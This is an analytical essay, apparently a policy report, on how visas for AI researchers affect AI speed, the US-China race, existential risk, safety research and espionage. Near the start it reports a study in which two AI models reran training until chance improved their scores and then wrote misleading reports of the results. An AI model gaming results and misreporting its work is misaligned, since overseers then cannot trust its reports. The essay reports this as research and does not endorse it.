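Much then depends on which tasks AI still cannot do. One such task may be choosing experiments, a skill that lets a good researcher get more from scarce chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on 8 open-ended problems in AI research, with 40 hours on a single chip for each attempt. Models and human experts proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

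The problems came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or somewhat more, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so this doesn't show that humans still have an advantage. The reason may be that forty hours on one chip is too little for anyone to invent much.

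In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) directly tested whether AI models can invent. They gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, adjusted for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training until chance produced better scores, then wrote misleading reports of the results, so a person would have had to check everything. The test covers only one human invention, and companies have released stronger models since. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar failure. Agents worked for six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers,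 and the original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after tests on poor data.

AI agents seem to be taking over more of the research work inside OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, one of them credited the company's coding agent with key insights. Visas for ordinary engineers therefore probably speed up AI less than they did two years ago. Visas for people who produce new ideas may speed it up more for now, since each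 of them can direct many agents, but this could change within a few years.

It could change sooner if AI progress became self-sustaining, so that it kept accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for this to happen, each one-point rise on a general index of AI capability would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent and think it is rising. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

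If such an acceleration happens, researchers who arrive before it can make it start sooner, but those who arrive afterwards will have little effect. A migrant who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not join a company until 2032, which could be too late to affect when the acceleration starts.

### Whether an earlier arrival is more dangerous

State risk is the danger that builds up each year the world stays in a particular condition. With today's weapons and laboratories, each year brings some chance of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that ends civilisation. Transition risk is the danger of a step itself, in this case the step to very capable AI that people may fail to control. Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling transition risk "step risk". He compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

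If advanced AI would end the background dangers, for instance by making vaccines very fast to produce, then its earlier arrival reduces state risk. It also increases transition risk if people would have used the extra time before a later arrival to prepare.

The illustrative example puts numbers on both effects. Suppose the background dangers amount to 0.12 percent a year, and that each extra year of preparation lowers transition risk by 0.6 percentage points. If very capable AI arrives a month sooner:

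- the world avoids a month of background danger: 0.12 ÷ 12 = 0.01 percentage points, or 1 basis point less risk
- it loses a month of preparation: 0.6 ÷ 12 = 0.05 percentage points, or 5 basis points more risk
- existential risk rises by 4 basis points on balance

The background figure is in line with some published guesses. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risks over the next hundred years, in *The Precipice* (2020), add up to about 9 percent without AI, or roughly 0.09 percent a year. The estimate for the value of preparation has much less support, and the sign of the effect depends on it. If transition risk is 10 percent, a value of 0.6 points a year means that a year of preparation removes 6 percent of that risk. If transition risk is only 1 percent and a year of preparation still removes 6 percent of it, preparation is worth 0.06 points a year, or half a basis point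 a month, and arriving sooner would reduce risk. With the same 6 percent reduction, the sign changes when transition risk is 2 percent.

| Background risk per year | Fall in transition risk per year of preparation | Effect of arriving a month sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.6 points | 4 basis points more risk |
| 0.12% | 0.12 points | No change |
| 0.12% | 0.06 points | 0.5 basis points less risk |
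| 0.6% | 0.6 points | No change |
| None that AI would remove | 0.6 points | 5 basis points more risk |

The last row matters because advanced AI might not remove the background dangers. If AI made engineered pandemics easier to cause, its earlier arrival would bring that danger forward too, and the increase in risk could exceed 5 basis points.

Losing a month of preparation may do serious harm. An earlier arrival date removes the last stretch before arrival, when researchers have the most advanced systems to study and probably the largest safety teams. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September 2026. Davidson argues that going slowly matters most in this late period. Rodriguez adds that when each model helps to build the next, shorter gaps between models leave less time to check that each is safe. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly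 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety measures could catch up.

On the other hand, preparation may depend more on frightening events than on how much time passes. OpenAI says its safety work grew much faster after its response to a security incident in July 2026. If companies and governments prepare mainly in reaction to powerful systems, building those systems a month sooner also brings most of the preparation forward. The true loss might then be well under 5 basis points, though it would have to be under 1 for an earlier arrival to be safer.

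### Economic models of growth and risk

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress makes humanity safer in the long run, and they give two arguments. The first assumes that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk at each level of technology is then roughly the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years spent there. A civilisation that spends ten years at a level with a yearly risk of 0.5 percent faces a total risk of about 5 percent, but only about 2.5 percent if it spends five years there. Acceleration may therefore raise the risk in the near future, because dangerous technologies come sooner, and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

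They also argue that faster growth can reduce risk by raising wealth. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less and survival more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. With good policy, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, and faster growth makes the safe period arrive sooner.

This is consistent with the illustrative sum, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allow for transition risk, the danger that comes with each step forward. Acceleration leaves the total transition risk unchanged if the danger of each step is fixed, but can raise it if haste makes each step more dangerous, as the figure of 0.6 points a year assumes. The wealth effect is also weaker for a visa policy than for economic growth in general, because extra AI researchers speed up one dangerous technology, while people become willing to pay for safety only as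 their incomes rise.

Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), works out how much risk people should accept in return for growth. In a simple version, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because 10 percent growth then makes up for a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Jones starts with a year of life worth six times annual consumption. How fast this number rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

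- If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, the number reaches ten after 40 years. By then consumption has grown about 55-fold, and the total risk taken is about one third.
- If extra consumption loses its value faster, as many economists think, the number reaches ten much sooner. Under one common assumption this takes about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent.

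Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would cure diseases, since they would then gain years of life as well as income.

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) comes closer to the question of timing, although its subject is biology. Clancy compares the normal course of science with a one-year pause, which delays both its benefits and the ability to engineer pandemics. Clancy takes forecasts of the danger from a tournament of subject experts and people with strong forecasting records. The gains in health and income from science outweigh the expected harm from pandemics that humanity survives. When the risk of extinction is included, the pause can be harmful or helpful, depending on which of the tournament's forecasts one believes and how much one values humanity's long-run survival.

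In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers when to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), counting only the interests of people already alive. Nearly all of them will die within decades without a great advance in medicine, so they may gain from building superintelligence even if it has a high chance of killing everyone. Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. On this view, extra researchers would help if they helped developers reach that capability sooner, but would do harm if the added competition made the pause harder to keep.

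Jones and Bostrom both ask which gamble is worth taking. Someone could accept Bostrom's whole argument, want AI sooner for the sake of people who are now old or ill, and still agree that its earlier arrival increases existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result bears more directly on whether faster development raises or lowers that risk, but it supports speed only to the extent that the danger comes from waiting.

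### Keeping out low-skilled workers may also speed up automation

Migration rules also affect how much companies want to automate. The development economist Lant Pritchett argues in *People Over Robots* (2023) that rich countries invest in labour-saving machines partly because they keep out people willing to do the work. Long-haul truck drivers earn a median of $23 an hour in the United States and around $4 an hour in the developing world. Since American firms cannot hire drivers from abroad, they have a reason to pay engineers to develop self-driving trucks.

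Historical evidence supports part of this argument. In 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had admitted Mexican workers for seasonal farm jobs. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018) that farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers. Growers switched to machines where suitable ones were available, as they did for tomatoes, and grew less of some other crops. But they mostly adopted machines that already existed, so this is weaker evidence that a labour shortage speeds up invention than that it speeds up adoption.

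A shortage of drivers or fruit pickers probably does little to speed up frontier AI, because the leading companies already hope to sell to almost every industry. It matters more for robotics and self-driving vehicles. Shortages of some skilled workers can also speed up AI, because a company that cannot get visas for programmers has more reason to buy coding agents, and that spending helps pay for the next generation of models. If a government closed its skilled visa programmes to slow down AI, higher demand for AI would therefore offset some of the effect. It might do better to admit more truck drivers and restrict only AI researchers, although keeping those researchers out could also narrow its lead over China.

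## Estimate the effect through the race between countries

Admitting AI researchers to the leading country may also extend its lead. Advocates of admission hope that a country with a secure lead will spend more time on safety, which would offset some of the danger of faster development. Game theorists have studied when this hope is reasonable.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The race works as follows:

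1. Chance gives each team a capability somewhere between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the disaster hurts every team equally.
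5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. Suppose first that all the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader can then take precautions until the second team has a reason to overtake it. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the lead, which is then also the value it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − enmity). These two values are equal when:

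leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25, and so a 75 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 reduces that chance to 50 percent, and a lead of 0.8 reduces it to zero. The scale is arbitrary, so these percentages are not forecasts. But in this model, a longer lead makes the race safer until the risk reaches zero.

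This happens because the leader has no other use for its lead. It gains nothing by finishing early or winning by a wide margin. But a real company can earn more with a better model, and a real government may want a military advantage.

The second team may also be in the same country as the leader. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* ranked models from both Anthropic and OpenAI above Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If visas help both American companies equally, their lead over Moonshot grows, but they stay as close to each other as before. The visas alone would not make either company more careful, though the American government could hold both to the same safety rules.

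More teams usually make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if enmity and the maximum capability are both 1 and capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. They therefore favour mergers and joint projects. A visa policy that makes it easier to found AI companies could do harm by adding teams, even if it lengthens the national lead.

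They also found, to their surprise, that knowledge can be dangerous. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take big risks, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the two teams are close in capability, however strong they are. Which situation is more dangerous depends on enmity and on how much capabilities vary.

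### When a wider gap raises the danger

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), luck also affects who wins. The paper defines decisiveness as how much a small advantage in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.2 has a 55 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and an 88 percent chance at 10.

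More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. Public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer when decisiveness is low, mainly because a state that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble. In highly decisive races, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy, because states that find they are close cut back sharply on safety.

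Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. A true public count might have prevented that rush. In the space race, however, the public launch of Sputnik showed American leaders that they were slightly behind and made them hurry. The cases show that both effects can happen, but they are a weak test of the model because they were chosen to fit it and each has other explanations.

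Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask in *Safety Not Guaranteed* whether a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk.

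Whether a wider gap between countries raises the danger depends on the state that is behind. If that state is moderately hostile, or its technology is too weak to win, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If it is very hostile and its current technology gives it a fair chance of winning, it gambles. In one of the paper's numerical examples, this gamble carries an 11 percent chance of disaster. If the same state caught up, it could achieve the same performance with a 1 percent chance of disaster, because it would understand the technology better. When such a state is behind, a gap is more dangerous than a tie, unless the gap is so wide that the state gives up.

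Armstrong and colleagues find that a longer lead is always safer because a state that is far behind cannot win, however many corners it cuts. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a state that is far behind always has some chance of winning. China's position in AI seems closer to the second case, since its companies are only months behind. But that model is about states deploying weapons or other strategic tools, which is a different kind of gamble from a Chinese company releasing a chatbot early. Stafford and colleagues also warn against using their results to justify helping one side, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better.

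### The case for a lead and the case against it

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known argument for staying ahead. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it when safety required more time. He argued that American companies could put extra work into controlling their systems just as those systems were improving fastest. Washington could then use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime.

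This argument is worth taking seriously because a government can regulate companies on its own territory much more easily than it can negotiate and verify a treaty. If every company capable of building very advanced AI were in America, a single law could slow them all down, but if a Chinese company were a few weeks behind, the same law might just put that company ahead.

A lead might also give the leader something to trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. Lengthening the American lead could therefore help or hinder an agreement, depending on how long the lead already is.

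Rendall and colleagues raise three objections to Aschenbrenner. First, China might try to stop America from reaching superintelligence. They think neither country is likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless, but that this could change if one side saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, adds to the danger of war. Second, an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone set up a dictatorship in America. If that dictatorship could never be removed, it would count as an existential catastrophe even though humanity survived. Third, Aschenbrenner assumes that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety.

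*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to think it would not. A country suffers from a global catastrophe whichever side causes it. In the paper's model, this shared danger doesn't affect each side's choice between racing and holding back, which depends instead on the fear that the rival will get there first. The result is less convincing if one side can make the catastrophe much less likely by being careful, because the leading side then has a selfish reason for caution as well as an altruistic one.

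Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches skilled people at most mental work) could completely dominate the loser. If they are right, China has less reason to panic about an American lead, but America also has less power to impose safety rules on China.

These objections apply more strongly to an openly declared race than to a change in visa rules. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence, but they think China may feel forced to race if Americans keep describing the competition that way. Chinese leaders would probably find a few thousand extra visas less threatening than a huge government programme to build superintelligence. But American politicians often need a reason to support immigration, and beating China is an obvious one.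 Their speeches in favour of the policy might then alarm China more than losing the researchers would.

### Have leaders spent their lead on safety?

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging example because it did not slow down even when its lead was secure. American leaders accepted its dangers partly because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany had clearly lost the war.

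The American government's recent record on AI is not much better. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has promised to remove regulatory barriers, but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. It took this position in 2025, when America's lead was longer by at least one measure. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which their developers keep private, on cyber tasks such as hacking. It put the best open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones through most of 2025, and recent Chinese models only 4 to 7 months behind in 2026.

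Some people then used the shorter gap as another argument against caution. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after the release of Kimi K3, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that America should not slow AI down with excessive regulation. *On Kimi K3* describes a similar reaction among commentators, who treat each strong Chinese release as a reason for American companies to drop their safeguards.

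A lead may therefore be necessary for caution without being enough to produce it. Officials who want to slow down may give up the idea if they are only one month ahead, and even a six-month lead won't persuade the others. In Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, for example, the business professor Ethan Mollick suggested that strong open-weight models could make the government doubt whether it should delay Anthropic and OpenAI by reviewing their models before release. Such a review uses up a little of America's lead, so it is harder to defend when that lead is short.

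The US government has also given up some of its lead for other reasons. Rendall and colleagues mention that it allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The decision suggests that the government is not racing consistently, but it did not create more time for safety work.

Companies' closest competitors are often American, so a longer national lead would help them slow down only if they agreed to do so together or the government required it. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in September 2026, he addressed the whole industry. OpenAI's safety work grew fastest after a security incident, which suggests that fear can make a company more careful even when its competitors are close.

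This record covers only two years and one administration, and the systems may not yet have seemed dangerous enough to justify a delay. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a country normally uses its lead to be more cautious.

### How large the American lead is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend on what is measured. The researcher Sebastian Raschka looks up when a closed model first matched each new open-weight model on a fixed set of tests. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out and 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, according to his figures in a Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

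| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model, general tests | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general tests | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2026 | Two recent Chinese models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's two estimates come from its page *Open-weight models*, which collects its work on the subject. Chinese models may be unusually weak at hacking, or general tests may overstate their abilities. *How far behind are open models?* supports the second explanation. It compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions.

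All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with America, because some open-weight models are American and a Chinese company could keep its best model closed. The estimates also leave out models that companies use internally but have not released. If American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, America's true lead is longer.

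A one-month lead also covers more progress than it used to. If AI now improves twice as fast as it did a year ago, a three-month lead is as large a gap in capability as a six-month lead was then. But people can do only half as much testing or lawmaking in three months as in six, unless AI speeds up that work too.

### How much of the lead comes from talent

Nobody has worked out how much of the gap comes from talent, how much from chips and how much from copying. The release of Kimi K3 shows why this is difficult. According to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote a week earlier that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to reach the frontier. Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, then released the model, and early assessments ranked it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, said a small and very talented team had made up for much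 of the shortage. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, so the shortage may be less severe than American export controls suggest.

*On Kimi K3* gives the team less credit. It attributes many of the gains to the model's size, since Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, and notes that a preliminary score put the model exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. It estimates the gap at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

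Chinese companies can also learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *On Kimi K3* argues that Moonshot clearly did this with Anthropic's Claude, but that it explains only part of the result. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, also said that distillation alone could not explain it, according to The Decoder.

Each explanation has a different implication for migration. To the extent that Chinese companies rely on distillation, extra researchers in America speed up China too, because better American models give Chinese companies better material to copy. If chips are the main constraint, taking researchers away from China does little to slow its progress, since the colleagues who stay each get more computing time. A visa policy lengthens America's lead most if Chinese companies depend on a small number of exceptional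 people who would be willing to leave.

In the illustrative example, the broad policy takes 150 researchers away from a rival country's laboratories. They would probably be recent graduates who would otherwise have joined many different companies, most of which could hire someone else. The loss would be severe if they were all senior people at one company, since 150 people is half of Moonshot's staff. Most of DeepSeek's known researchers never left China, which suggests that American visas would not reach the people who matter most.

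### What another month of lead is worth

Suppose, generously, that the illustrative broad policy lengthens the American lead by a month. In the earlier sum, arriving a month sooner raised existential risk by 4 basis points, so each month of lead that America spends on safety lowers it by 4. A longer lead may also add danger by alarming a rival or by concentrating power. In basis points:

change in risk = added danger − 4 × months spent on safety

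A government that gains a month of lead might use more or less than that month. One that feels secure for the first time might also use some of the lead it already had, while another might use none.

| Extra months spent on safety | Added danger | Effect on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 6 basis points less |
| 1 | 1 basis point | 3 basis points less |
| 0.5 | 2 basis points | No change |
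| 0 | None | No change |
| 0 | 3 basis points | 3 basis points more |

The policy also brings very capable AI sooner, and these figures leave out the danger of that. The events of 2025 and 2026 make the lower rows more plausible for the current American government. But researchers who arrive in 2027 may affect the lead for a decade, and a later government might be much more willing to slow down. Whether an extra month of lead helps or harms depends largely on who governs when very capable AI is close, and nobody can know that when the visas are issued.

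## Estimate the effects through safety research, espionage and politics

In the calculations for speed and for the race, every migrant makes AI more powerful. Some migrants would instead work on making it safer, and a few might pass their employer's secrets to a rival. Campaigning for a visa policy can also affect laws on AI, even if the campaign fails.

### How many safety researchers are migrants

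The AI safety field is small. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time researchers worldwide, with 600 in technical work and 500 in governance. This count is only a rough guide because it comes from a summary written by a language model.

Many people enter AI safety through MATS, a programme that pairs trainees with experienced researchers for 12 weeks. In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS reports that roughly half of its fellows are international and that about 80 percent of former fellows now work in AI safety or security. It had trained 446 people by then.

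There is very little evidence on how much visa problems have harmed safety research. One commenter in the forum discussion *Immigration policy that could slow AI* wrote that they had forced many people out of Berkeley, California, where much of the field works, including some of the field's most valuable researchers. This is one person's impression, and the commenter gave no count.

The loss from each refusal may be smaller than it looks. MATS fellows who cannot enter the United States can often work in London or remotely instead. MATS also received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, so if a visa problem keeps one fellow away, the next person on the list can take the place. Such substitution works well for ordinary fellows but badly for exceptional ones, as it did for the companies that lost the H-1B lottery.

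### Why the ratio matters more than the number

Suppose that 1,000 people worldwide do safety research, alongside the 9,000 who build frontier systems in the illustrative example. Suppose also that one in ten of the migrants under the broad policy does safety research, and that safety research depends on chips as much as capabilities research does. The policy adds the work of 467 people, so:

- 420 of them do capabilities research, which is 4.7 percent more than before and brings very capable AI about 0.9 months sooner
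- 47 of them do safety research, which is also 4.7 percent more than before and adds about 0.9 months' worth of progress on safety over the five years

The two effects match because the migrants have the same mix of jobs as the people already in the field. The world finishes the same amount of safety research before very capable AI arrives, but in slightly less time. A government that counted only the safety researchers it had admitted would think the policy had left the world better prepared.

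Research is only part of preparation, because legislatures and regulators also need time, which more safety researchers cannot give them. If research makes up half of the value of preparation, a month's worth of research lowers risk by 2.5 basis points instead of 5.

| Share of migrants who do safety research | Risk added by faster AI | Risk removed by extra safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9 basis points | 1.2 basis points |
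| 10% | 3.7 basis points | 2.3 basis points |
| 20% | 3.3 basis points | 4.7 basis points |

On these assumptions, safety research outweighs speed if more than about 15 percent of the migrants do it.

The true share is probably closer to 10 percent. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, a 2021 survey report, reports that half of the American AI workforce and two thirds of graduate students in related subjects were born abroad. If migrants make up about half of both the safety field and the AI workforce, safety research is about as common among migrants as among everyone else. The comparison is loose because "international" MATS fellows have a foreign nationality, while foreign-born workers may have been American citizens for decades.

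The broad policy might do worse than this. It adds visas to the H-1B cap, and the lottery favours high wages. Non-profit safety organisations generally pay less than AI companies and would find a $100,000 fee much harder to afford. The share of safety researchers among those admitted could fall to 5 percent, and their work would then offset less than a third of the danger from speed.

### Safety work inside AI companies

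Many safety researchers work for the companies that build the most powerful systems, and people disagree about whether this helps. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer, but it also sells better, and the income pays for the next model. A participant in the discussion of the Talent Mobility Fund observed that OpenAI's safety approach relies on AI to align AI, which gives even its safety staff a reason to want more capable systems. Defenders of this work point out that only the companies' own staff can study the newest models closely before release.

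Judging by the illustrative figures, the objection matters less than it first seems. The safety field is a ninth the size of the capabilities field, so one more person makes a much larger difference to it. A safety researcher would raise risk on balance only if they sped up capabilities more than five times as much as a full-time capabilities researcher does. That is unlikely for most people, but it could happen if someone invents a technique that makes every company's products more useful.

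### What recent espionage cases show

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While still at Google, he founded a company in China, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government programme in Shanghai that recruits people with technical skills.

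In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison on the remaining counts (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The United States later imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

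Stricter entry rules would probably not have stopped Ding. He came to America in 2010 for a master's degree and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He began copying files twelve years after he arrived, so an official reviewing his student visa would have found no evidence of it.

A second case has no known link to China. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, and prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no sign that he had improperly taken source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The criminal complaint does not explain what he wanted the recordings for.

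Many alleged thefts benefit other American companies. Elon Musk's xAI is suing a former engineer who allegedly took secrets about its chatbot before joining a competitor, according to Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise*. Companies and others filed about 1,500 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, a fifth more than the year before. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026), OpenAI alleges that the employee took files about an unreleased device before returning to Apple, which denies the claims. Leaks like these don't change America's lead, but they keep the leading American companies close together, which makes it harder for any of them to slow down.

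These cases cannot show whether migrants are more likely than natives to steal. Half of the workforce was born abroad, so many defendants would be foreign-born even if origin made no difference. Investigators also probably look harder at employees with foreign ties. Foreign governments try to recruit Americans too. The Justice Department has charged two Chinese nationals who allegedly tried to recruit members of the US armed forces, and an intelligence service could approach an American-born engineer the same way.

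### How much theft extra migrants would add

Suppose 1,000 people already have access to a secret that a rival wants, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of passing it on. The chance that at least one does is 63 percent. If a visa policy adds 100 people like them, the chance rises to 67 percent. The increase is small because the secret was already likely to leak.

Even this may overstate migration's effect on espionage, because if a foreign intelligence service can manage only ten sources, more migrants give it more choice but not more spies. But small leaks may be more useful together than separately, since each one helps the rival make sense of the others.

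A major theft could erase most of America's lead. US government tests put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind in May 2026 and another about six months behind in July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If a theft shortens the lead by six months, making one about 3.5 percentage points more likely shortens it by 0.2 months on average. If losing a month that America would have spent on safety adds 4 basis points of risk, this adds slightly less than 1 basis point.

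Espionage is therefore unlikely to outweigh the effect through speed. It could cancel the benefit of a longer lead if that benefit is small. To cancel one extra month of lead, the policy would have to raise the chance of a theft that erases six months of lead by 17 percentage points, which would require both very poor security and many new arrivals.

### When suspicion drives researchers away

Attempts to prevent espionage can also help a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the American military during the Second World War. In 1950 American officials accused him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. They kept him under close restrictions until 1955, then let him leave for China. The government had worried about the papers in his luggage, but China gained far more from his knowledge, which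 he used to lead its development of ballistic missiles.

Qian Xuesen mattered enormously to China in 1955 because it had very few rocket scientists. China now has many AI researchers. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford, which found that China was training researchers at home and also regaining some who had spent years in America. One researcher leaving America for China would therefore probably change less today, unless that person knew something unpublished.

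People who leave America may also go somewhere other than China. In 2025, 30 Chinese researchers were working on AI in the United States for every one in China who had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). China also seems worried about losing researchers. 24tv.ua's *Ведущие китайские инженеры в области ИИ больше не могут выезжать за границу* reports that AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official permission to travel abroad. If China enforces this rule widely, easier American visas will attract fewer of the people whose departure would slow China down most.

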